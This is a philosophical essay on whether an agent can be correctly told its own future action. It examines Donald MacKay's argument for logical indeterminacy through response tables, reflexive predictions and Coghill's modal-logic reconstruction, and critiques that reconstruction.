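# Can an Agent Be Correctly Told Its Own Future Action?

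## What it means to tell someone what they will do

A prediction of what someone will do that would otherwise have been true can become false if they hear it, because hearing it can change what they do. Donald MacKay, a Scottish brain scientist, based an argument for human freedom on this point in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists who publish forecasts and logicians who study programs that reason about themselves have faced the same difficulty.

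A regular customer at a café has ordered the soup every Tuesday for a year. One Tuesday, out of her hearing, the waiter tells the cook, "She'll have the soup," and she does. If the waiter had said it at her table instead, she would have ordered the salad, because she dislikes being so predictable. The waiter says the same words on the same grounds in both cases.

What the waiter said in the kitchen was a *secret prediction*, one that the agent does not learn before acting. At the table it would have been a *told prediction*, one that reaches the agent before it acts. ("Agent" here covers anything that takes in information and acts on it, machines included.)

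Telling someone what they will do can remove the basis for the prediction, and it can also make the prediction false. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, imagines an observer who works out a person's next action from a complete reading of their brain. The reading is taken before the person hears the prediction, so it cannot include their having heard it. Telling them therefore removes the basis for the prediction, but the prediction may still come true. Coghill's own hotel breakfast is an example. An observer would predict a full English without beans, and Coghill, on hearing this, would believe it and leave out the beans as always. For the café customer, unlike Coghill, hearing the prediction affects the choice it is about.

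### The response table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Fatalism, by contrast, holds that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. If determinism is true, the customer's order follows from the earlier state of the world, which includes whether the waiter speaks to her. Her order can therefore be fixed in each situation and still differ between situations.

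A *response table* lists what an agent would do if told nothing and if told each possible prediction. Let A be ordering the soup and B ordering the salad. A deterministic agent does either A or B in each of three situations (the waiter tells the agent nothing, "A", or "B"), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible agents.

One more term is needed to read the table. A *self-consistent prediction* is a prediction that comes true when it is told.

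| Agent | Told nothing | Told "A" | Told "B" | Does the secret prediction survive telling? | Self-consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Yes | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | Yes | A and B |
| 3 | A | B | A | No | None |
| 4 | A | B | B | No | B |
| 5 | B | A | A | No | A |
| 6 | B | A | B | Yes | A and B |
| 7 | B | B | A | No | None |
| 8 | B | B | B | Yes | B |

If the waiter predicts what agent 3, 4, 5 or 7 would do if told nothing, telling the agent that prediction makes it false. The waiter could still tell agents 4 and 5 a different prediction that would be correct, but any prediction told to agents 3 and 7 would be false. Only these two are *contrarian agents*, meaning that each does something other than whatever it is told it will do.

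The customer in the café could be agent 3 or agent 4, since she orders soup if the waiter says nothing and salad if he tells her she'll have the soup. Which one she is depends on what she would do if he said, "You'll have the salad." If she would order the soup out of spite, she is agent 3, and the waiter cannot correctly tell her what she will order. If any remark about her habits would make her order the salad, she is agent 4, and "You'll have the salad" would have been correct. The same prediction would have been false if he had made it only to the cook, because she would then have ordered the soup.

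"The secret prediction survives telling" and "some prediction survives telling" are different claims, and an argument that refutes the first may not refute the second. Let *s* be what the agent does when told nothing, and let *f*(P) be what it does when told the prediction P. The secret prediction survives if *f*(*s*) = *s*. Some prediction survives if there is any P for which *f*(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point of *f*, and theorems about when one must exist are important for published forecasts. Because *s* does not appear in *f*(P) = P, agents 3 and 7 have the same outcome although they do opposite things when told nothing.

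Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, arrive at the same equation and expect that it will generally have no solution, except in cases such as an agent that does whatever it hears it will do. The two-action table does not support that expectation, because the equation has a solution for three of the four ways of responding to the pair "A" and "B".

The gap between the two claims widens with more actions. An agent with *n* possible actions can respond to hearing its silent action in *n* ways, only one of which matches, so the secret prediction fails in (*n* − 1)/*n* of the tables. No prediction works if the agent responds to each of the *n* possible predictions with a different action from the one predicted, which happens in ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ⁿ of the tables. With three actions there are 81 tables, of which the secret prediction fails in 54 and no prediction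 is self-consistent in 24. With ten actions, the corresponding shares are 90 per cent and about 35 per cent.

These numbers count the ways of filling in a table. They don't measure how common such agents are, because nobody drew the eight agents from a population. If most people ignored what waiters said about their lunch, nearly everyone would be agent 1 or agent 8. One person can also fit more than one row, since being told what they will do might affect their choice about soup but not about beans.

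Where two predictions are self-consistent, as for agents 2 and 6, the teller determines what happens by choosing which one to tell. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) describes an economist whose worthless theory implies that a sound bank will soon collapse. The bank is fine if the economist keeps quiet, but if the prediction is published, customers rush to withdraw their savings and the bank fails. If we also assume, as is natural, that the bank would have survived a forecast of good health, then the bank and its customers behave like agent 2. A prediction can therefore be correct when told even if it isn't based on any insight.

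### What the table leaves out

The "told" columns cover what an agent hears, whether or not it believes it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The growers hear the forecast, believe it and use land for other purposes, so the glut never comes. If they had dismissed the forecast, they would have planted as before and the price would have fallen. Harel therefore holds that publicity matters only because it can lead to belief. The response table still works, because an agent's trust in the speaker is part of the agent's makeup, and the table records only the resulting action. But working out what the agent would be *right to believe* requires splitting each "told" column into one for belief and one for disbelief, and MacKay's argument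 depends on that split.

Harel also objects to definitions that compare what happened with what would have happened had the prediction stayed private, because nobody can observe the latter and so a scientist cannot test for the effect. Harel instead proposes following a theory over time, to see, for example, that its predictions of the wheat price were accurate before the growers came to believe it and inaccurate afterwards. This is sensible for an economist who has a series of prices, but it helps less with a single choice, such as one café order. There the response table has to be a claim about what the agent *would* do, supported by whatever is known of how the agent works. That support can be very good for a simple machine, since an engineer can read the wiring or reset the machine and run it three times. For a café customer it is mostly guesswork, because nobody can return her to the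 state she was in before she heard the waiter's remark.

The table also leaves out chance. Kopec calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if telling it is enough to make a true prediction false or a false one true, and *weakly reflexive* if telling it changes the probability of the predicted event. Suppose a customer would order soup nine times in ten if left alone, but six times in ten after the waiter says "She'll have the soup." The waiter's prediction is then weakly reflexive. Kopec thinks strongly reflexive predictions are unlikely to occur in the social sciences, where chance plays some part in almost everything. That seems right for elections and banks. The deterministic table is still the place to begin, because it allows an exact answer to whether any correct prediction can be told, and because MacKay claimed that the difficulty remains even without chance.

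### Determined, predictable, tellable

People often confuse three questions about an action: whether the past and the laws of nature determine it, whether an outsider can predict it, and whether anyone can correctly tell the agent what it will be. A yes to one does not imply a yes to either of the others.

An action may be determined without being predictable. In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until forecasts fail, so an observer with limited instruments and time cannot foresee the outcome, even though the laws of nature determine it. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. The waiter could be right about the soup for a year even if a truly random event in the customer's nerves might, on a rare day, lead her to choose the salad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism and predictability have no logical connection for human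 beings and other finite predictors.

An agent's action may also be fixed and predictable even though no one can correctly tell the agent what it will be. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a box that turns on a green light when it is given the prediction "Red" and a red light when it is given "Green". In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) points out that an ordinary deterministic computer program can do the same with 0 and 1. How these devices work is no mystery, and they have no freedom in what they do, yet every prediction they receive is wrong.

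An outsider can still correctly predict what such a machine will do, as long as the machine isn't given that prediction. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor must give the machine some answer and, finding none that would be correct, gives it 0 by default. The machine then produces 1. A second observer who knows about the default can work this out and write down "1" without telling the machine. If the machine were given that note instead of the 0, it would produce 0 and the note would be wrong.

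Rummens and Cuypers place their successful observer outside the universe because, they argue, anything inside it has some physical influence on everything else. This is stricter than necessary for most purposes. They grant that an astronomer may ignore the gravitational effect of the calculations on Jupiter's orbit, and the effect of a forecast in a sealed envelope on a box with two lights is similarly negligible.

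Finally, an agent can be easy to tell what it will do even if nothing determines what it would do when told nothing. Suppose a customer always orders what the waiter says she will have, but lets a perfectly random coin choose between soup and salad if he says nothing. Nobody can predict her order if the waiter keeps quiet, yet he would be correct if he said "You'll have the soup" or "You'll have the salad." Either statement counts as a self-consistent prediction, though it may seem more like a suggestion or an order, because the definition by design requires only that the words come true. The existence of a correct told prediction is therefore no sign that the teller has found out something about the agent that was settled in advance.

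### Possible worlds

Philosophers standardly analyze statements about what an agent would do, or must do, in terms of possible worlds. A *possible world* is a way things could have been, specified in every detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* gives the example that you could have gotten up later today, which means that there is a possible world in which you did. A statement is *possible* if it is true in at least one possible world and *necessary* if it is true in all of them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* also explains. Suppose you got up at seven. Then "You got up at seven" is true but not necessary. "If you got up at seven, you got up before eight" is necessary, because it is true in every world, including those in which you slept until noon.

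Each column of a response table describes a different possible world. The waiter keeps quiet in one and speaks in the others. Coghill's repair of MacKay's argument relies on a similar contrast, between a world in which only the observer has the information and one in which the subject has it too. If determinism is true, two such worlds with the same laws must have pasts that differ somewhere, or the waiter could not speak in one and stay silent in the other. But the comparison only requires the customer to be in the same state in both worlds up to the moment the waiter would speak.

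Suppose our laws of nature are deterministic. Then in every world with those laws, if the customer is in exactly that state, in those surroundings, and the waiter says nothing, she orders the soup. This conditional is necessary across those worlds, but it does not follow that her ordering the soup is necessary, because in some of them the waiter speaks and she has the salad. Logicians call the inference from "necessarily, if P then Q" to "if P, then Q is necessary" the *modal fallacy*, and Coghill finds it in MacKay's statement of his case.

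## MacKay's brain scientist, whose prediction fails once it is told

In the late 1940s a small group of scientists interested in the brain, including Alan Turing, began meeting at the National Hospital in London as the Ratio Club. At a meeting in about 1952, MacKay described a puzzle he had found while imagining that he could inspect any part of his own brain (Coghill quotes his later account). Looking at the part that handles vision would change the activity there, so it would have some states that other people could see but its owner never could. MacKay often compared this to the howl that starts when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

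A written report could replace the picture and avoid the problem for vision, but not for the part of the brain that embodies a person's beliefs. Anyone who read and believed a report on their own beliefs would then have a belief that was missing from the report.

MacKay first published the idea in 1954. He developed it in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (*Mind*, 1960) and returned to it in his Eddington lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe* (1967). In "Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?", an essay for the magazine *Christian Graduate*, he credited the basic logical point to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future states.

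In 1960, MacKay challenged what he called the stock argument against free will, which Norman (2004) quotes in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*. According to this argument, if physics fixes everything that happens in my brain, and my decisions can be read off from what happens there, then a fully informed observer could know what I will choose before I choose it. My feeling of freedom would therefore be an illusion that comes from ignorance. Some defenders of free will reply that quantum events leave gaps in the physical explanation. MacKay did not rely on this reply, because science might fill the gaps and because a random event in the brain would make a choice less the person's own. He took no position on whether the brain is deterministic, but granted that it is for the sake of argument and tried to show that the conclusion still does not follow.

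### From a brain state to a breakfast

MacKay's argument starts from a working assumption of brain science, which he described in *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985). Whenever a person has a conscious experience, such as believing that the cat is outside, something is true of their nervous system that would not otherwise be true. Several brain states may go with the same belief, but a belief cannot change unless the brain changes too.

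The thought experiment adds an observer, whom Norman calls Anna, who knows the laws of nature and can read a brain in full detail without disturbing it. Before breakfast she examines the part of a man's brain that embodies his beliefs and writes a *state specification*, a complete description of that part's state, B, at one moment. She uses B, together with the laws and everything else that will affect the man, to work out that he will do A, which is to choose porridge rather than prunes (MacKay's example).

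Suppose Anna shows the man her specification and he believes it. He now believes "I am in state B", which he did not believe when he was in B. A new belief requires a different brain state, so he is no longer in B and his new belief is false. If Anna corrects the specification and shows it to him again, the same thing happens.

MacKay said that a statement has an *unconditional claim to assent* from a person if that person would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it. A correct prediction of when the sun will set tonight has such a claim on everyone, because the sun will set then whatever anyone thinks. The specification of B has no such claim on the man, since he would be wrong to believe it. MacKay concluded that no complete specification of a person's immediate future has an unconditional claim to that person's assent, even if physics is deterministic. He called this *logical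 indeterminacy*.

MacKay's argument applies even if Anna never shows the man her prediction. In *MacKay vs. Cramer* (1986), a reply to the critic J. A. Cramer, MacKay complained that Cramer had missed this. MacKay was asking whether there is a prediction, perhaps unknown to the man, that the man would be right to believe and wrong to reject if he knew it. If there is none, the man's future is not "inevitable for him" in MacKay's sense, even if Anna has a correct prediction that she keeps to herself.

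MacKay tied this to a definition of freedom, which Coghill divides into four conditions:

1. The decision is up to the agent, in that it will not happen unless the agent makes it.
2. The agent is in a position to make it.
3. No complete specification of the outcome already exists that the agent would be correct to accept as inevitable.
4. The agent could falsify any prediction of the outcome, if they knew of it.

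A determinist can accept conditions 1 and 2 without any argument about predictions, so the argument depends on conditions 3 and 4. MacKay's own sentence is a little weaker than Coghill's list. Its single condition is that there is no specification that the agent would be both correct to accept as inevitable and unable to falsify.

In the *Christian Graduate* essay MacKay used a similar test to sort human actions. A sneeze that has gone far enough is involuntary, because you could not help or hinder it even if someone gave you a prediction of it. The choice between porridge and prunes is voluntary, because a prediction would only give you another chance to make up your mind. He put physically undetermined events in the brain in a separate class, "spontaneous", and thought they might account for new ideas but not for responsibility.

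### Is Anna's secret prediction true?

If Anna says nothing, the man eats porridge and her forecast is right. MacKay still denied that it had been *true*. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he called a claim true only if anybody would be right to believe it. Since the man would be wrong to believe the forecast, MacKay called it merely "valid" for Anna.

The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected to this in the journal *Analysis* in 1960, arguing that a statement can be true for everybody even if one person cannot believe it. Jones cannot believe the statement "Jones is mistaken in thinking that today is Tuesday" without contradicting himself, but if today is Wednesday, the statement is true for everybody, including Jones.

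According to Norman, MacKay replied that he agreed with Williams's principle that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. But he concluded, against Williams, that nobody should call the forecast true without qualification, because it would be untrue for the man. He also pointed out that Jones has made an error about the date, while the man at breakfast has made no error. Williams answered that the man's difficulty was one of cause and effect. Reading the forecast would upset the data on which Anna based it, but an astrologer who had somehow got the same forecast from the stars would not have that problem. After breakfast, the man could say "Provided I had not heard the forecast, I was certain to have porridge", and Williams thought this was exactly what Anna had known beforehand.

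Williams was right about truth. Anna predicted that the man would have porridge, nobody told him, and he had it. Her prediction was therefore true, even though it might have failed if he had read it. Norman defends MacKay by saying that it begs the question of freedom to give statements about a person's future a fixed truth value. That complaint would be fair in a debate about whether determinism is true, but MacKay had granted determinism. If determinism holds and Anna keeps quiet, the earlier state of the world has already settled what the man will eat.

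A second round of criticism began in 1970, when P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans published *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Others joined in, including the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote on free will and the speed of computation. J. W. N. Watkins made the most constructive contribution in 1971. He agreed with MacKay that free choices are undetermined but disliked truths that vary from person to person, so he proposed to include the condition of secrecy in the prediction. Anna, the cook and the man can all believe "If nobody tells him, he will have porridge."

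MacKay objected that this understated what Anna knew, since she had a definite forecast with no "if" in it. He added that no statement, however many conditions it included, could settle the matter in advance for the man, who still had to make up his mind. This is correct. The man can accept Watkins's conditional, but hearing it makes its "if" false, so he can't learn from it what he will have for breakfast today. Still, the conditional gives everyone the same truths, which was Watkins's aim. MacKay conceded, in a passage that Coghill quotes, that the man has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a correct prediction of his choice. He would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret expectations.

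After that concession, the man's position seems to be ignorance. Fink sides with Watkins in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* and calls it ignorance too. MacKay resisted the word because there is no evidence the man could use, so he has not overlooked any. But Anna knows what the man will do if nobody speaks to him, and he does not. In some people this ignorance cannot be removed, because telling them what they will do would change what they do, but telling agents 1, 2, 6 and 8 in the response table would remove it.

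### Can anyone correctly believe a full description of their own brain?

MacKay's texts contain three claims that are easy to run together:

- No one can correctly believe a state specification of themselves at the moment it describes.
- No prediction of a person's action is both correct for that person to believe and mistaken to disbelieve.
- No one can correctly be told what they are about to do.

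The claim about state specifications is the best supported. Let *b* be the state the man is in if nobody tells him anything, and let *g*(X) be the state he reaches when he hears and believes the specification X. Then *g*(*b*) is never the same as *b*, because in *g*(*b*) he believes the specification of *b* and in *b* he does not. A secret prediction of his action, unlike a specification of his complete state, is sometimes still correct after he is told it.

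Some other specification might still remain correct once the agent is told it. A *compensated prediction* is one that already takes into account the effect of telling it. Making one here means finding an X for which *g*(X) = X. MacKay thought this was impossible, because an observer who tried to allow for the effect of the description would then have to allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end.

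A correct prediction can exist even if the series of corrections leading to it never ends, as MacKay's own example of breathing illustrates. He accepted that a scientist could correctly tell a man his breathing rate, even if the excitement of reading the figure altered it. Suppose the man breathes 14 times a minute if told nothing, and 12 + *r*/4 times a minute if told the rate *r*. If he is told 14, he breathes 15.5 times a minute, and if he is then told 15.5, he breathes 15.875 times. Further corrections get closer to 16 without reaching it, but if the scientist tells him 16, he breathes 16 times a minute. The scientist could have found this figure directly by solving *r* = 12 + *r*/4. Fink makes the same point against Popper, arguing that a prediction that has to include its own effects poses an equation, and that some equations of this kind have solutions.

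MacKay held that beliefs differ from breathing because a description of a man's beliefs has to describe the part of his brain that receives it. This does create a special difficulty, because a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself with something added. Anna could therefore never finish a specification that spelled out each of the man's beliefs in full, including his belief in the specification. She might avoid this by writing "and he believes everything on this page." Computer programs can contain complete descriptions of themselves by a related trick. It is doubtful that a human brain could take in such a page, but this difficulty alone does not prove that it could not.

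A shorter argument, which Norman calls the condensed version, avoids the regress. A complete specification of what the man believes must include whether he believes that specification. If it includes his believing it, it would be false if he disbelieved it, and if it includes his not believing it, it would be false if he believed it. Either way its truth depends on his attitude to it, so it cannot be both correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve. This proves that no state specification has an unconditional claim to its subject's assent, which is weaker than the claim that nobody can ever correctly believe one but is enough to meet MacKay's definition of logical indeterminacy.

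### Why the choice can still be foretold

"He will have porridge" leaves out nearly everything about the man's brain, including whether he believes the prediction. It is therefore not a state specification, and the condensed argument does not apply to it.

The longer argument does not apply either. Anna reasoned that if the man is in B, he will have porridge. Telling him takes him out of B. But "if B, then porridge" and "not B" together imply nothing about breakfast, because many other brain states also lead to porridge and the new one may be among them. Coghill notes that the prediction is therefore "undefined" for the subject, not false. Telling the man removes Anna's grounds for the prediction, and she would need to recalculate to find out whether it is still correct.

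MacKay claimed much more than this in the *Christian Graduate* essay. He wrote that "no voluntary act of mine can be predicted to me", and that an observer who tried would be caught in the endless regress. The breakfast case involves no regress, because Anna has only two forecasts to choose from, "porridge" and "prunes", and can work out what the man would do after hearing each. Unless he is a contrarian agent, at least one of the two will come true if she tells it to him.

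A member of MacKay's audience, Major C. W. Hume, came close to this point in the discussion printed with *Man as a Mechanism*. He imagined the scientist calculating that the man, on being told "porridge", would choose prunes "out of cussedness". The scientist could then tell him "porridge" and privately write down "prunes". MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private note would lose its validity if the man saw it. The note would certainly lose its basis, since the scientist had calculated only what the man would do on being told "porridge". Whether it would also turn out false depends on what the man would do on being told "prunes", which Hume did not say. As with the café customer and her salad, this also determines whether the scientist could have told him anything correct about his choice.

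Hume also asked whether a computer program could be in the same situation. MacKay said that a program could reproduce the logical aspects, but that nothing is true or false *for* a computer, because only persons believe things. The distinction matters to him because he thought logical indeterminacy set human beings apart from every other mechanism. A box with two lights can also be built to falsify the predictions it is told, so if anything sets people apart here, it is that they have beliefs.

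MacKay later softened the strong claim. In *The Clockwork Image* (1974), as Coghill quotes it, he allowed that some descriptions of a person's brain may have as good a claim on that person as on a detached observer, or almost as good. Such descriptions have to be vague enough, or refer to a time far enough ahead, or concern parts of the brain that believing them would hardly affect. Coghill once asked MacKay about the Gospel story in which Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him, and Peter does so a few hours later. MacKay replied only that this was like a parent encouraging a child by saying that the child will win a race. If that comparison is right, some actions can be correctly foretold to the people who will perform them.

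### Correct to believe, mistaken to disbelieve

To test the remaining claim, about assent, we need to split the "told" column of the response table by whether the agent believes the prediction. The table below shows what an agent might do in each case after hearing "You will do A".

| If the agent believes it | If the agent disbelieves it | Correct to believe? | Mistaken to disbelieve? | Example |
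|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | Yes | A sneeze that has gone too far to stop |
| A | Not A | Yes | No | A child who wins a race only if she believes she will |
| Not A | A | No | Yes | Growers who plant less wheat only if they believe a forecast that they will plant too much |
| Not A | Not A | No | No | A customer whom any mention of soup puts off ordering it |

A prediction has an unconditional claim to the agent's assent only if the agent does A in both cases. MacKay's thesis holds only if an agent who chooses freely never does A in both cases.

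MacKay treated compensated predictions like the case of the child in the race. He accepted that an observer could arrange for a prediction to come true if and only if the agent believed it. The agent would then be correct to believe it, but would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, since disbelief would make it false. MacKay concluded that the outcome was still up to the agent.

William Hasker, a philosopher who thinks that determinism rules out freedom, challenged MacKay on this in 1978. Hasker first suggested that Anna could start with a prediction that ignored its own effect, calculate that effect, revise the prediction and repeat until the changes became negligible, much as with the breathing rate. Norman thinks MacKay would have answered that nerve cells fire partly at random, so even a tiny difference might matter. But someone who has granted determinism cannot give that answer, and Anna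 doesn't need the approximations anyway, because there are only two possible breakfasts.

Hasker's main objection was that Anna's prediction can include the man's believing it. If his brain is deterministic and she has calculated that he will believe her, he can no more disbelieve her than turn into a toad. MacKay replied that it doesn't matter what the man *can* believe, because the prediction would not be equally sound if he did not believe it.

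MacKay was entitled to this reply. It makes sense to ask what would happen if the man disbelieved Anna even if he is certain not to, just as it makes sense to ask what the café customer would have ordered if the waiter had kept quiet. But the reply works only against predictions that mention their own acceptance. Suppose Anna says, "You will have porridge, and you will believe me." If the man disbelieves her, the second half of her prediction is false, which makes the whole prediction false even if he does have porridge. If she says only "You will have porridge," his disbelief doesn't make her prediction false, and the reply fails.

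*Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice* (Feucht 1999) also considers predictions that include the agent's response to them. If a prediction says that the agent will believe it, the agent can believe it and it can be true. Feucht regards a prediction that says the agent will *not* believe it as logically indeterminate, on the grounds that an agent who does not believe it thereby believes it. That seems to be a mistake. If the agent does not believe "You will not believe this", then it is true, and other people can say so. The agent is in the same position as Jones, who has the wrong day.

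Coghill's hotel breakfast is a harder case for MacKay than either of these. An observer tells Coghill that his breakfast will come without beans, and it does. Coghill uses the example only to show that a prediction can be told to someone, believed, and correct. It appears to show more, because there is no reason to think he would have had beans if he had disbelieved the observer. He was therefore correct to believe the prediction and would have been mistaken to disbelieve it, and the prediction was about an ordinary voluntary choice.

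A defender of MacKay could answer that people cannot disbelieve predictions of their own deliberate actions in such a detached way. On this view, disbelieving that you will leave out the beans means intending to have them, so you will have them. This may be true of someone who has just made up their mind and is able to act on it. It isn't true in general, because people misjudge what they will do. Peter, for example, disbelieved the prediction that he would deny Jesus, and then he denied him.

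MacKay's answer to compensated predictions therefore saves his thesis for state specifications but not for actions. Hasker's final objection was that even the surviving part is empty, because it is true by definition. If "unconditional" means "sound whether or not the agent believes it", a complete account of the agent's beliefs cannot be unconditional. Only tautologies follow from a tautology, he argued, and "I am free" is not one, so MacKay's criterion of freedom must be wrong. Coghill replies that MacKay was not trying to derive anything further, because the openness of the future was itself his conclusion.

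The sneeze shows why that reply is not enough. A man about to sneeze has beliefs, so no complete specification of his brain has an unconditional claim to his assent. By that standard his future is as open as when he chooses his breakfast, although MacKay counted the sneeze as involuntary. To separate the sneeze from the choice of breakfast, MacKay needed the test that uses predictions of actions, but that test groups Coghill's refusal of beans with the sneeze. The obvious difference is that Coghill could have had beans if Coghill had wanted them, while nobody can stop a sneeze at that stage by wanting to. MacKay's wording requires that the agent be unable to falsify the prediction, so this difference might be enough to keep the refusal free. But many philosophers already use this distinction to reconcile freedom with determinism, and drawing it does not require a brain scientist or a prediction.

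Coghill nevertheless thinks that restating the argument in modal logic can repair it.

### Two people in conversation

MacKay extended the idea from one person to two. In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, he wrote that when people talk seriously, each forms a picture of the other's aims and standards and is open to being changed by the other. A complete specification of either person's brain must then include details that reflect that person's picture of the other. No complete specification of the pair's present or immediate future can be independent of what the two of them think of it. Their joint future is therefore indeterminate for both of them until they settle it between them, even if every process in both brains is deterministic. Coghill adds that a third person who took no part in the conversation could still, in principle, predict how it would go.

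The extension changes who can be a detached observer. Anna could predict the man's breakfast because nothing passed from her to him. If she discusses it with him, she becomes part of what she has to predict, and she is no more bound than he is to accept a complete account of the two of them. MacKay applied this even to God, who in his view could not both be in dialogue with people and have a complete specification of what they and he would do next.

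As with a single person, the argument applies to complete specifications, not to every fact about what will happen. Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling over a bicycle, and a mutual friend says, "You'll settle on fifty pounds." By saying this, the friend changes both their brains and joins the conversation. They may still settle on fifty pounds, perhaps because the friend has given them a figure they can agree on.

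## The argument rewritten in modal logic

MacKay held that the man's porridge was inevitable for Anna but not for the man. Coghill argues that it was not inevitable for Anna either, and that MacKay went wrong by committing the modal fallacy, which his earlier critics had missed. Coghill then rebuilds the argument using possible worlds and concludes that once Anna has told the man about the state of his brain, both breakfasts are possible.

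### Where "necessarily" belongs

Two sentences about the man look almost the same:

- Necessarily, if he is in state B, he has porridge.
- If he is in state B, then he necessarily has porridge.

Here □ means "necessarily" and A stands for having porridge, so the first is □(B → A) and the second is B → □A. If determinism is true, the first holds in all worlds with our laws. The second does not follow, just as it did not follow that the café customer's soup was necessary.

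English makes the two easy to confuse, because in "If you got up at seven, you can't have got up at nine" the "can't" seems to apply only to the second half. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* finds this confusion in an argument it takes from Maimonides, that if God knows someone will be good, that person is compelled to be good. Nobody can know something false, so God cannot know this while the person turns out bad, but it doesn't follow that the person could not have been bad.

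Coghill's case against MacKay concerns two expressions, "unconditional claim to assent" and "inevitable". Coghill thinks that hardly anything except a necessary truth has an unconditional claim on everyone. Even MacKay's example of the time of sunset depends on where you are. Coghill once told an audience in Birmingham that the sun would set at 5:41 that day, and they all accepted this until they learned that Coghill meant in Livingston, Scotland. Coghill takes "inevitable" to mean "necessarily the case", or true in every possible world. By that standard, □(B → A) has a claim on everyone, and the man can accept it as readily as Anna can. "He will have porridge" is true in only some worlds, so it is inevitable for nobody. MacKay could make it inevitable for Anna only by invalidly inferring B → □A from □(B → A).

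This charge relies on a meaning of "inevitable" that MacKay did not use. In the passage from *The Clockwork Image* that Coghill quotes, MacKay says that there is no complete specification of your immediate future that you would be unconditionally correct to accept, and adds that "in that sense" your future is not inevitable for you. What Anna secretly forecasts is inevitable for her in the same sense. She is correct to believe the forecast and would be mistaken to disbelieve it, since her opinion never reaches the man. This does not require him to have porridge in every possible world. MacKay's choice of word makes the modal fallacy easy to commit, but his conclusion does not depend on that fallacy.

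Exposing the fallacy also does not answer everyone who thinks that determinism rules out free choice. The best-known argument for that view is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which Cyr and Gilley (2025) set out in *No Easy Compatibilism*. It starts from a conditional that is necessary if determinism is true: if the world was in a certain state before there were any human beings, and the laws of nature are what they are, then the man has porridge. The other premises are that nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws. Van Inwagen adds a rule that if nobody has a choice about P, and nobody has a choice about whether P leads to Q, then nobody has a choice about Q. It follows that the man has no choice about having porridge. The "necessarily" stays in front of the whole conditional, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or the rule.

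### The silent world and the informed world

Coghill's reconstruction compares a world in which Anna keeps her reading to herself with one in which she tells the man. With ◇ for "possibly" and ¬ for "not", it runs as follows:

1. In both worlds, □(B → A).
2. In the silent world the man is in B, so he has porridge.
3. Nobody can change what has already happened, a fact that philosophers call *accidental necessity*. Once B has occurred in the silent world, □B is true, and with line 1 this gives □A. Porridge is then inevitable for everyone, including the man.
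4. In the informed world the man hears about his state, and this takes him out of it, so ¬B.
5. Line 1 and ¬B together imply nothing about breakfast.
6. Both breakfasts are therefore possible in the informed world: ◇A and ◇¬A.
7. No informed man can be in B, so line 6 is not an accident of this case. It holds necessarily.

Many philosophers think that a free agent must have been able to do otherwise. Coghill derives this ability in line 6, and claims to do so without giving up physical determinism. Critics could object if MacKay simply assumed the ability.

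The trouble is the step from line 5 to line 6. Suppose a shop is always shut on Sundays, and today is not Sunday. These two facts don't settle whether the shop is open, but it doesn't follow that it could be either open or shut today. Today may be Wednesday, and the shop may always be shut on Wednesdays too.

Similarly, the informed man's brain is not in B but in some other state, C. If physical determinism holds in his world, as Coghill says it does, then C leads to one particular breakfast, so either □(C → A) or □(C → ¬A) is true. If he resembles agent 1 in the response table, who does the same thing whatever anyone tells him, he has porridge in the informed world just as surely as in the silent one. A second observer who reads C and keeps quiet can predict this. A brain that is not in B is still in a definite state, so B's absence for everyone in the informed world does not support Coghill's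 claim that indeterminism holds there.

*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2012) defines possibility exactly, using complete histories of the world. At a given time, one history is *accessible* from another if the two are identical up to that time. Something is possible at that time if it happens in at least one accessible history. If determinism is true, two histories that are identical up to some time are also identical ever after, so each history is accessible only from itself. Then "possibly p" and "possibly not p" are never both true, as List points out, so line 6 is false by this definition.

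Line 6 is true if "possible" means only "true in some possible world with our laws" and some brain state leads to prunes. But in that sense both breakfasts are also possible in the silent world, where Coghill says porridge is inevitable. It is also possible in that sense for a man about to sneeze not to sneeze, since there are worlds with our laws in which nothing tickled his nose.

### The past in both worlds

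The contrast between Coghill's two worlds comes from treating the past differently in each. In line 3 the man's brain state counts as necessary because it has already occurred, but in line 6 it doesn't count as necessary. The table shows the result of applying the same rule to both worlds, assuming that some brain state leads to prunes.

| | Possible breakfasts in the silent world | Possible breakfasts in the informed world |
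|---|---|---|
| Laws and past held fixed | Porridge | Whichever one C leads to |
| Laws held fixed, past allowed to vary | Porridge and prunes | Porridge and prunes |

Coghill's conclusion combines the top left cell with the bottom right one. Neither row describes a man who is unfree until Anna speaks and free afterwards.

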